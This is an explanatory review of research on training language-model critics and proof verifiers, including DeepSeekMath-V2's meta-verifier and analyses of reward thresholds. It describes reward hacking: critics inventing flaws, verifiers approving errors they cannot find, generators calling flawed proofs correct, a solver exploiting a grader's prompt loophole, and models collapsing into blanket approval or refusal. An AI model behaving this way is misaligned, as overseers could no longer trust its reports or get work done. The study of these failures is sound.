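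The collapse is stronger evidence for even matching than the recovery. With 3,400 test steps, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the second round's 0.9-point gain may be due to chance. The 4.8-point fall is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from a single training run, so it could have other causes.

The team also used the critic to supervise a solver as it worked. Whenever the critic rejected a step, the solver rewrote it, up to five times. With Qwen2.5-32B as the solver, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.0% on 500 MATH problems and from 14.4% to 17.7% on AIME 2024. A solver distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 87.7% to 92.3% on the MATH problems but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on AIME.

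### Where the averages conceal more approval

The average of a critic's recall on correct steps and its recall on wrong steps can rise while the critic gets worse at finding errors. Chen and colleagues reported both recalls separately for PRM800K and for DeltaBench, a benchmark of long chains of reasoning by models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. Half of the test steps are wrong, so the share of steps the critic approves can be calculated from the two recalls.

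| Test and training stage | Recall on correct steps | Recall on wrong steps | Average | Share of all steps approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, imitation only | 67.8% | 74.2% | 71.0% | 47% |
| PRM800K, one round | 59.4% | 86.1% | 72.8% | 37% |
| PRM800K, two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% | 75.8% | 49% |
| DeltaBench, imitation only | 45.9% | 64.0% | 54.9% | 41% |
| DeltaBench, one round | 68.4% | 49.3% | 58.8% | 60% |
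| DeltaBench, two rounds | 68.2% | 52.8% | 60.5% | 58% |

On PRM800K, the first round made the critic more likely to flag steps as wrong. It caught 86.1% of the wrong steps but approved only 59.4% of the correct ones. The second round reduced these false alarms. The final critic approved 7 percentage points more of the correct steps and caught nearly 3 points more of the wrong ones than the critic trained only by imitation.

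On DeltaBench, the same first round had the opposite effect. The critic approved many more steps, and its recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 49.3%, then rose only to 52.8% after the second round. The final critic therefore missed 47% of the errors, compared with 36% before self-play. Chen and colleagues present the critic's higher average as evidence that training on short solutions can generalise to long reasoning, although the average rose only because recall on correct steps had improved by more than recall on wrong steps had fallen.

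The critic became better at telling right steps from wrong ones, although it also approved more of both. If it had only switched some of its earlier objections to approvals at random, until recall on wrong steps fell to 52.8%, recall on correct steps would have risen to only about 55%. It actually rose to 68.2%.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how common errors are. If one step in ten were wrong, self-play would raise the share of the critic's objections that are correct from about 12% to 16% on DeltaBench and from about 20% to 25% on PRM800K. Most of its objections on both benchmarks would still be false alarms.

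The game did not directly control how the critic balanced false alarms against missed errors on long reasoning. The solvers were Llama and Qwen models that wrote short solutions, so the −1 penalties for false alarms and missed errors applied only to steps in short solutions. The untrained Qwen model had approved just 21.8% of the correct steps in DeltaBench, which suggests that it tended to reject steps because of the long-reasoning style itself. Training reduced this tendency, but the model also flagged fewer real errors.

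### A critic that is paid to mislead

In the Critic-Discernment Game, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, the model that tries to deceive is a critic. A prover solves a math problem and is then shown a critique. A helpful critic points out the mistake if the solution is wrong, and a misleading critic invents one if the solution is correct. The prover isn't told which critic wrote the critique and must decide whether to revise its solution.

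The helpful critic gets a reward of 1 if the prover changes a wrong answer to a right one, and the misleading critic gets 1 if the prover changes a right answer to a wrong one. The prover gets 1 for ending with the right answer, plus a bonus if its first answer was also right. This trains the prover to tell real objections from false alarms, which a person reading a critic's reports also needs to do.

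After two rounds, Wang and colleagues tested whether the prover, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had become better at judging individual steps. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.3% on grade-school problems and from 55.4% to 67.5% on MATH problems. The test contained 200 correct and 200 wrong steps and covered only problems that the model could usually solve. GPT-4o identified the errors.

Removing either critic from the game made the prover worse at checking its own work. Reviewing its answers to MATH problems raised the untrained model's accuracy by 1.0 point and raised accuracy by 1.4 points after the full game. It lowered accuracy by 0.5 points after training with the helpful critic alone and by 3.0 points after training with the misleading critic alone. A prover that receives only honest objections can do well by always accepting them, and one that receives only false objections can do well by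 ignoring them all. Wang and colleagues suggest that the one-sided games encouraged these habits.

The strength of the opponent seems to have mattered here too. Before training, the misleading critic was easy to resist, and the first round barely changed the Llama model's accuracy on MATH, which went from 49.4% to 49.0%. In the second round, against a trained misleading critic, accuracy rose to 51.7%. However, a smaller Qwen model did best after the first round, so the evidence is only suggestive.

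### Recovering from a corrupted argument

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both polluter and agent. Its method, GASP, takes a correct chain of reasoning by the model, cuts it off at some point and removes roughly the next tenth of the text. The polluter replaces the missing passage with a plausible but misleading one, and the agent continues from there. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it still reaches the right answer, and the polluter gets a reward of 1 if it doesn't.

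At first the agent almost never recovers, so GRPO has little to learn from. If it recovered 2% of the time, a group of eight attempts would contain a success only about 15% of the time. Self-Play Critic's failed second round had the reverse problem, because the sneaky generator rarely won.

The solution was to give the agent examples to imitate. The researchers show the model the original and corrupted passages together and have it write a short repair. They then train it to produce the same repair when it sees only the corrupted passage. For Qwen3-8B, they measured how often the model recovered from passages that GPT-5 had corrupted, and how often it could find and explain the first error in someone else's solution:

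| Training | Recovered from the corruption | Found and explained the first error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 18.2% |
| Game alone | 44.4% | 26.9% |
| Game with repairs written by GPT-5 | 66.9% | 40.7% |
| Game with the model's own repairs | 98.7% | 95.1% |

The model's own repairs worked better than those of a much stronger model. Li and colleagues think this is because the model was already fairly likely to produce its own repairs, so a small update could make them common. The adversarial game accounts for only part of the improvement, and little of the improvement in explaining errors.

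These rates cover grade-school problems that the model had solved in all four trial attempts, so they are weak evidence of how well it finds errors in problems it can't solve. They also don't include a false-alarm rate, but accuracy on ordinary grade-school problems rose from 84.9% to 93.7%, which suggests that the model wasn't ruining good reasoning with unnecessary repairs.

### Paying only for errors that a validator confirms

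Self-Play Critic and the Critic-Discernment Game reward critics for a correct verdict or for changing an answer. *RLAC* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, adds an external check on the alleged error. The generator writes an answer, the critic names one likely error in it, and a validator checks that claim. If the claim is correct, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

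This setup makes it possible to train a generator on answers with too many requirements to check one by one. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to prompt s passes check c, and 0 if it fails. An answer is fully correct only if it passes every check, which means that even its worst check must equal 1. The game therefore looks for

max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c),

with the critic learning to choose the check that the answer is most likely to fail.

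In one experiment, the generator wrote short biographies. The critic picked out a suspicious fact, and the validator looked for it in the biography and compared it with Wikipedia. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 when the critic chose which facts to check.

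In the other experiment, the generator wrote programs and the critic proposed test cases. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, using about 192,000 test runs. Training that ran all the available tests raised the score to 55.9 and used about 7.9 million runs.

*RLAC* also shows that a critic becomes less effective when it stops learning. In the programming experiment, 42.3% of a fixed critic's tests initially exposed a real error, but only 33.9% did after three rounds. Its tests had become minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator had learned to pass them without fixing its bugs. When the critic continued to train, the rate stayed above 39%.

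In biographies, a slightly higher share of Qwen3-4B's facts were correct after training with the fixed critic (82.5%) than with the trained one (81.7%), but only because the model wrote less. Its biographies contained an average of 19.6 correct facts before training, 17.8 after training with the fixed critic, and 21.6 after training with the trained critic.

The critic in this game must always name an error, so it can't get a reward by approving, and an invented error is rewarded only if the validator mistakenly accepts it. The critic still raises many false alarms. By the sixteenth round of the biography experiment, the validator was rejecting about 60% of the trained critic's claims and about 81% of the fixed critic's. Some false alarms are unavoidable, since the critic has to name an error even in a flawless biography. Anyone using such a critic would therefore also need a reliable validator.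 When the researchers replaced the validator's decisions with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the generator's 61.9% before training.

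## DeepSeekMath-V2: checking whether the reported flaws exist

A validator can't settle a dispute about a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose by running it, as it can with a program, or by consulting Wikipedia, as it can with a biography. In November 2025, the AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and judges such proofs. Shao and colleagues trained it using a meta-verifier, a model that reads a critique and checks whether the reported flaws exist.

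### Scoring a proof

DeepSeek's verifier also does a critic's work. It reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any flaws, and gives the proof one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but the proof has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 if it contains a fatal error or a severe gap

A proof that relies on a published result must also prove that result, or it can't score 1.

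The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a DeepSeek model write the proofs. The model had no special training in proofs and tended to write short, faulty ones, so the team made it revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs.

As before, the score reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore earns 0.5. The total reward multiplies this by a format reward of 1 or 0, so an analysis without a summary or a score earns nothing. Neither part depends on whether the reported flaws exist, so, as with other verdict-only rewards, a verifier can earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

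### Scoring the critique

The team first trained a verifier on this reward. Experts then read its analyses and rated each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The meta-verifier learned from these ratings by reinforcement learning, with a reward for coming close to the expert's rating. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and follows these rules:

- If all the reported flaws are unfounded, the rating is 0.
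- If some are real and some unfounded, the rating is 0.5.
- If all are real, the rating is 1, or 0.5 if the analysis is worded inaccurately or its score doesn't fit the flaws it found.

The verifier then trained further on the product

reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's rating.

A critique might score the false calculation from earlier, √53 = √(49 + 4) = √49 + √4 = 9, as 0 because it claims 53 can't be split into 49 and 4. The score is right, so the score reward is 1. The only reported flaw is invented, so the meta-verifier should rate the critique 0, and the product of the two is 0.

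In the earlier example of eight critiques, rewarding only the verdict gave the three invented objections the same advantage as the two sound ones. With the product reward, only the sound critiques earn 1. Their advantage is +1.73, while the invented objections and the approvals get −0.58.

The table gives the rewards for other cases, assuming that the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly.

| Experts' score for the proof | Verifier's analysis | Score reward alone | With the meta-verifier |
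|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scores it 0 for a real fatal flaw | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Scores it 0 for one real and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Scores it 0 for invented flaws only | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Scores it 1 and reports no flaws | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 0.5 for an invented flaw | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Scores it 1 and reports no flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Scores it 0.5 for an invented flaw | 0.5 | 0 |

The meta-verifier never penalises a verifier for missing a flaw. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that reports no defects, "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. Only the score reward discourages false approvals, and only weakly when the flaws are minor. Suppose a verifier estimates that a proof deserves 0.5 but can't find the flaw. Without meta-verification, guessing at a flaw would earn 1. With it, guessing earns more than approving only if the guess has more than an even chance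 of being confirmed. Training this way will lead the verifier to invent fewer flaws, but it also gives it a stronger incentive to approve a proof when it can't identify what is wrong.

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier that gave these ratings also supplied the reward, so the verifier may have gained partly by learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. The average could also have risen because the verifier reported fewer flaws. The unchanged accuracy makes a general shift towards approval unlikely, but the verifier could have left doubtful flaws out of its analyses of proofs that it still rejected. Shao and colleagues don't report what share of the real flaws it found.

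### Do better reasons lead to better verdicts?

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward directly. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons.

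The group then trained its own verifier from Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, using GRPO. It tested a reward for the verdict alone against one that also covered the reasons, then added further measures one at a time:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
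| With more expert-annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if eight passes all agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it reject invalid proofs without making it reject more valid ones. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the 4.8-point gain amounts to fewer than five proofs. Adding repaired proofs as correct examples made a much bigger difference. They restored the balance after the extra annotated proofs, which were mostly invalid, had pushed the verifier towards rejection.

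Kong and colleagues also gave their meta-verifier an easier task. It is given the experts' analysis of each proof and only has to compare the critique with it. Its judgments agreed with those of human raters 96.7% of the time. It can also mark a critique down for missing an error. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge each reported flaw without an expert analysis, which is harder but also works on proofs that no expert has read.

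*LeanPRM* (2026) instead trains a verifier on individual steps, with supervision from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The reward depends on the verdict, the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. A critique that flags the correct step 53 = 49 + 4 lowers the first share, and one that misses the false step lowers the second. This penalises invented and missed errors without a model to judge the reasons, but it requires a label for every step.

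### Paying a generator to admit its errors

Shao and colleagues also used the verifier to train a generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws, so they added a reward for honest self-assessment.

The generator writes a proof, then an analysis of it in the verifier's format. The verifier gives the proof a score s, and the generator's own analysis gives it s′. The reward is

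format × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's rating of the self-analysis].

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls it correct | 1 |
| 1 | Scores it 0 for an invented flaw | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Names the minor flaw and scores it 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Calls it correct | 0.50 |
| 0 | Names the fatal flaw and scores it 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Calls it correct | 0 |

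A generator that can't fix a flaw in its proof earns a higher reward by reporting the flaw than by hiding it. Writing a flawed proof just to report the flaw never earns more than writing a correct proof, which earns at least 0.76. Finding the flaw and repairing it before answering earns the most, raising the reward from 0.24 to 1.

A generator that suspects its proof is wrong earns less for saying so if it can't name the flaw. Suppose it thinks the proof has a 40% chance of being correct and is otherwise fatally flawed. Calling the proof correct earns, on average, 0.24 × 0.4, or about 0.10, for the self-assessment. Calling it wrong earns 0.24 × 0.6, or about 0.14, if the generator can always name the real flaw. If it can do so only half the time, calling the proof wrong earns about 0.07, which is less than it would earn by calling the proof correct.

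The reward also measures honesty against the verifier's score instead of the truth. If the verifier overlooks an error and gives a wrong proof a score of 1, a generator that calls the proof correct earns the full reward, while one that points out the error earns 0.76.

NVIDIA left this part out of a later system. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely follows DeepSeek's reward but sets the weights to 1 and 0, so only the proof's score counts. The system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main competition for school students. However, its training data included 52,016 examples of meta-verification, which one version of the model learned to imitate.

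### Labelling new proofs by repeated checking

As the generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs training on them. Experts can label the new proofs, but this takes longer as the problems get harder. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. The experts then mostly had to check whether reported flaws were real, which is the meta-verifier's job, so the team automated the whole procedure:

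1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports flaws m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If the checks confirm no flaw in any analysis, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

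This procedure lets a small minority of analyses decide the label. Imagine a fatal error that the verifier finds in only one analysis out of ten, and suppose that k is 2 and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. A majority vote would almost always approve the proof. The procedure gives these results if the analyses are independent:

| Analyses per proof | Labelled as flawed | Discarded or sent to experts | Labelled as correct |
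|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49% | 33% | 19% |
| 64 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Without the meta-verifier, letting a minority of analyses decide a proof's label would be dangerous, since each extra analysis is another chance to invent a flaw. The meta-verifier's checks filter out most invented flaws, provided that it recognises them. Even a rejected flaw can leave a proof unlabelled. If one analysis wrongly scores a proof 0 while several others correctly find a minor flaw and score it 0.5, the procedure doesn't assign a label, because no valid analysis supports the lowest score.

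The calculation depends on the verifier finding the error at least some of the time. If no analysis finds it, taking more samples doesn't help, and the proof enters the training data as correct. Training then rewards the verifier for approving proofs with that kind of error, which can make it more likely to miss such errors. The meta-verifier can't catch the missed error, because it checks only the flaws that an analysis reports.

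In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they don't give a figure for the agreement or the values of n, m and k.

### Competition results, and who graded them

For hard problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs, giving priority to analyses that found flaws. It repeats this until a proof passes all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. The final generator both writes and checks the proofs in this search.

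| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems, no revision | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas | DeepSeek's verifier |
| 31 problems considered for IMO 2024, with self-revision | Scores rose as the model made more attempts | DeepSeek's verifier |
| IMO 2025, full search | 5 of 6 problems | Human experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024, full search | 4 of 6 problems, with partial credit for another | Human experts |
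| Putnam 2024, full search | 118 of 120 points | Human experts |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini gives DeepSeek an advantage, because its generator was trained to satisfy this kind of verifier and the other models weren't. The scores given by human experts are stronger evidence. Those for the two olympiads would have earned gold medals, and the best human score in the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates, was 90. However, the experts worked for DeepSeek's project and were not the competitions' official graders.

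DeepSeek's experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad problems from Google DeepMind. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives its score on the harder half as 61.9%, compared with 65% for the Google DeepMind system that won gold in 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reuses DeepSeek's procedure of generating, checking and revising proofs, reports 73.8 for DeepSeekMath-V2 on the same problems, graded by another DeepSeek model and averaged over 64 attempts. The 12-point difference suggests that model graders can give considerably higher scores than people do, even with many repeated judgements.

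Shao and colleagues report that fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model typically identified the real flaws in proofs it couldn't complete. That suggests the self-assessment was useful. But the competition results measure the whole system, including a search that Dang and colleagues estimate cost up to $3,000 per problem. These results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because that would require a comparable run with a verifier trained on scores alone.

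### Wrong proofs that pass every check

NVIDIA's system has the blind spot that repeated checking can't remove. It uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the original model, one trained by imitation and one trained by reinforcement learning. The two trained versions each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks all 16 times.

Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, using a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to decide which were correct. They chose many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are useful for comparing rules but don't show how often errors occur in general.

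| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Because the system requires unanimity, a single objection, even a mistaken one, is enough to reject a proof, so the system rejects most correct proofs. During a search this mainly causes delay, since a rejected proof can be revised or submitted at the end. The same strictness would do more harm in labelling, where a wrongly rejected proof would become a false example of an error. DeepSeek's extra check on each objection is meant to prevent that.

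The system accepted 25 of the 300 proofs. The jury gave full marks to 23 of them, 6 out of 7 to one with a small formal slip, and 0 to the last. That last proof relies on the false assumption that columns can be rearranged without affecting the problem, and a counterexample shows that its answer is wrong. The three versions of the model had given it full marks in all 24 of their judgements.

Combining verifiers that make different mistakes can reduce the number of incorrect proofs accepted. The imitation version alone accepted eight incorrect proofs. Adding the version trained by reinforcement learning eliminated six of them, while adding the original model eliminated only two. However, quite different models can still agree on a wrong grade. At IMO 2026, the system's own verifier and the outside jury both put its total at about 32 of 42 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The verifier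 and the jury had both given too much credit to the proofs for the same two problems, which the official graders gave one point each.

Repeated revision can also leave a proof with only the errors that the grader misses, because the solver keeps removing whatever the grader flags. Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for a search that settles on a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader rate as basically correct. They cite an earlier system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 28 of 30 hard problems, its internal grader gave a solution full marks five times, but most of those solutions were completely wrong. The researchers found that the solver had exploited a loophole in the grader's prompt.

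To avoid this, their own system extracts the doubtful claims from a proof and gives each one to fresh copies of the model without the surrounding argument. One copy tries to prove the claim and another tries to disprove it. If the claim is disproved, the solver has a specific reason to abandon the proof. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench for about $9 per problem. That score isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 61.9%, because it came from an automatic grader and the underlying model is newer.

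The risk is greater when the generator and the verifier are the same model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) warns that training such a model on its own verdicts can make it approve its own answers more often, which raises the reward without improving the answers. The method therefore checks each answer repeatedly, trains the verifier only on cases where the checks clearly agree, and penalises overly permissive approvals. DeepSeek's verifier doesn't change while the generator trains, so the generator can't make it more lenient during a round. But the generator starts from the verifier's weights, so the two may miss many of the same errors.

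Human audits can reveal errors that the models have in common. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that developers generally cannot detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts from what they observe during this kind of training. They propose using audits of correctness to push training away from accepted errors and towards correct answers. In DeepSeek's labelling procedure, experts may review disputed proofs, but a proof with no confirmed flaw is automatically labelled correct. An audit would also have to sample these undisputed proofs.

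## When the reward teaches a critic to approve, and when to see bugs everywhere

Approving a program or a proof often means only that nobody has found an error in it. Bottman and Oblomkov studied what a model learns when training checks its bug reports but rewards its approvals without checking them.

Their critic reads a Python function and its specification. It can answer CORRECT, or it can answer BUGGY and give a counterexample, which is a single call on which the function should fail. An automatic check runs the call on both the function and a reference solution. It accepts the counterexample if the reference runs normally and the function returns something different, crashes or times out. The rewards are:

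| | CORRECT | BUGGY, counterexample works | BUGGY, counterexample fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy program | b | r | 0 |
| Correct program | b | Impossible | 0 |

A critic gets the same reward for approving a buggy program, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff, as for approving a correct one. They could have caught bluffs by running hidden tests but deliberately didn't, so that each buggy program stands in for one whose bug the tests miss.

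### The reward at which looking for the bug wins

Let p be the share of the critic's counterexamples that work. On a buggy program, an approval always earns b, while an attempt to show the bug earns r with probability p, or pr on average. Suppose GRPO samples n answers and k of them approve. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group's mean reward but, unlike standard GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. The expected advantages are then

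- approval: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- attempt: k/n × (pr − b)

These have opposite signs. Whatever the mix of answers, the update favours attempts to find bugs if pr is greater than b, and approvals if pr is smaller.

For one of their models, p was 0.735 and b was 0.3, so an attempt earns more on average than an approval only if r exceeds 0.3/0.735, or about 0.41. When r is 0.51, an attempt earns about 0.375 on average, compared with 0.3 for an approval. In a group with three approvals and five attempts, each approval then has an expected advantage of −0.047 and each attempt +0.028. When r is 0.327, an attempt earns only 0.24 on average, and the signs reverse.

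r can therefore be smaller for a critic that is better at finding counterexamples. If only 10% of its counterexamples worked, r would have to be more than ten times b. A very low p also gives the critic little to learn from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model received almost no reward for long periods when only tests that exposed a wrong program counted. They first reward a model for writing valid tests, and only later for tests that also make a wrong program fail.

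Dividing by the standard deviation would move the threshold. If every attempt in a group works, the rewards differ only by r − b, so dividing by that small spread strengthens the push towards attempts. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the threshold would fall from r = b/p to about r = b, but they didn't train a model this way.

### How correct programs add to the pressure to approve

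Half of the training programs are correct. On these, CORRECT earns b and BUGGY earns nothing, so training rightly makes approval more likely. But the same model judges both kinds of program, and the shift towards CORRECT carries over to the buggy ones. The fuller condition for the critic to report more of the buggy programs after an update is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b).

The terms depend on h, the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a given program:

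- W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy programs, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones. A program adds 0.25 if the model is evenly split and almost nothing if it nearly always gives the same verdict.
- p̃ is the success rate of counterexamples, averaged over the buggy programs with the weights h(1 − h).
- c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task, c equals b.
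- s measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the two kinds don't affect each other and 1 if every update moves both equally.

The condition comes from adding up the effects of all the programs. On average, each program pushes the verdict in proportion to h(1 − h) times the difference in reward between BUGGY and CORRECT. That difference is pr − b for a buggy program and −b for a correct one. Bug reports become more likely if

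W_t(p̃r − b) − s × W_o × b > 0,

and dividing by W_t × b gives the condition above.

For the model with p = 0.735, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and s was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. The weighted success rate p̃ was 0.67. For bug reports to rise from the first step, r must exceed 0.3 × 1.92/0.67, or about 0.86. This is roughly twice what the simple condition requires, with pr/b at about 2.1 using the unweighted p.

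Once the model approves nearly all of the correct programs, W_o is close to zero and κ disappears, which leaves the simple condition. The analysis therefore predicts three outcomes:

- Below pr/b = 1, approval wins unless the critic's counterexamples improve in time.
- Between 1 and 1 + κ, the critic first approves more buggy programs and then recovers, provided that it is still making some attempts.
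- Above 1 + κ, it reports more bugs from the start.

The formula gives only the direction of one small update. It assumes that all pairs of programs of the same kind influence each other equally, and that the model chooses its verdict at the start of the answer. The models in the code and logic experiments had learned to state the verdict first, but a critic that reasons at length before reaching a verdict may behave differently.

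### Which critics collapsed into approval

The code experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and Phi-3.5-mini, which is slightly larger. Bottman and Oblomkov made buggy programs by taking reference solutions for short Python exercises and changing each in one place, for example by swapping an operator or shifting an index by one. One of these programs was the arithmetic-progression function with n − 2 in place of n − 1. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model approved this function when it gave its most likely answer, although three of its eight sampled answers contained a working counterexample.

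The table shows the verdicts on 337 buggy and 337 correct programs held out from training.

| pr/b | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
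| 1.60 | – | – | 58% | 86% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Most runs lasted 100 steps, but those at a ratio of 0.80 lasted 30 and Phi's run at 1.25 lasted 200. At ratios below 1, both models ended up approving almost everything.

At 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model labeled buggy dipped early, as predicted. It fell from 66% to 26% in ten steps and to 0% by step 30, then climbed to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped the run at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had failed.

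To check whether the correct programs caused the dip, the researchers trained the Qwen model at the same ratio on buggy programs alone. After ten steps it called 92% of buggy programs buggy, but by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy. Zhan and colleagues also trained debugging models only on buggy programs, with unit tests as the sole reward, and those models became more likely to edit correct programs.

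The main logic task asks whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model can show that it does with a proof, or that it doesn't with a complete list of everything that can be derived. Although a checker can verify both, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model a reward of 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate an unchecked CORRECT verdict. They measure honesty as the share of underivable goals that the model labels underivable. They count a run as collapsed if this share ends at 20% or less, and as surviving if it ends at 60% or more.

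In the third task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered grade-school math problems. It earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Saying "I don't know" is the safe choice here, so a collapsed model refuses questions it could answer. At the initial accuracy of 0.701, answering should earn more on average than saying "I don't know" if λ is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

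The model abstained on 1–3% of the problems at a quarter of that penalty and on at least 99% at four times the penalty, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the penalty, it still answered 94% of the problems because its accuracy had risen past 75%, the level above which answering at that penalty has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

Across the three tasks, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs slightly below 1 also recovered.

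### A checker compared with a lottery

Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery to explain these recoveries. When the model calls an underivable goal underivable, the lottery gives a reward of r with a fixed probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the supporting list is valid. The average reward is the same as the checker's at first, but better lists don't increase it.

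The table gives the final share of underivable goals that the model called underivable, for problems with proofs two or three levels deep.

| Proof depth | pr/b | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0% (2 seeds) | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 68–85% (4 runs) | 0–1% (4 runs) |
| 2 | 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 20–47% (3 runs) | About 0% (3 runs) |

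In the checked runs at 0.95, the model's success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.86 or 0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the attempts improving and the attempts disappearing. One run fell to 6% at step 80 but reached 68% by step 160. If the attempts disappear completely, GRPO has nothing left to compare and the model can't recover.

The success rate could also have risen because the model stopped attempting hard problems. To test this, the researchers compared its attempts with the starting model's on the same problems. At the end of the runs at 0.95, the success rate was 12 points above the starting model's overall rate. Better attempts accounted for about 11 of those points, and easier problems for about 1.

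The researchers also simulated the race and recorded a prediction before running the depth-3 experiment. They gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of surviving after 160 steps and expected every lottery run to collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, and all three lottery runs collapsed. With so few runs, predicting that most would fail was an easy test to pass. The comparison with the lottery is stronger evidence, because the two rewards had the same average at the start but led to very different results.

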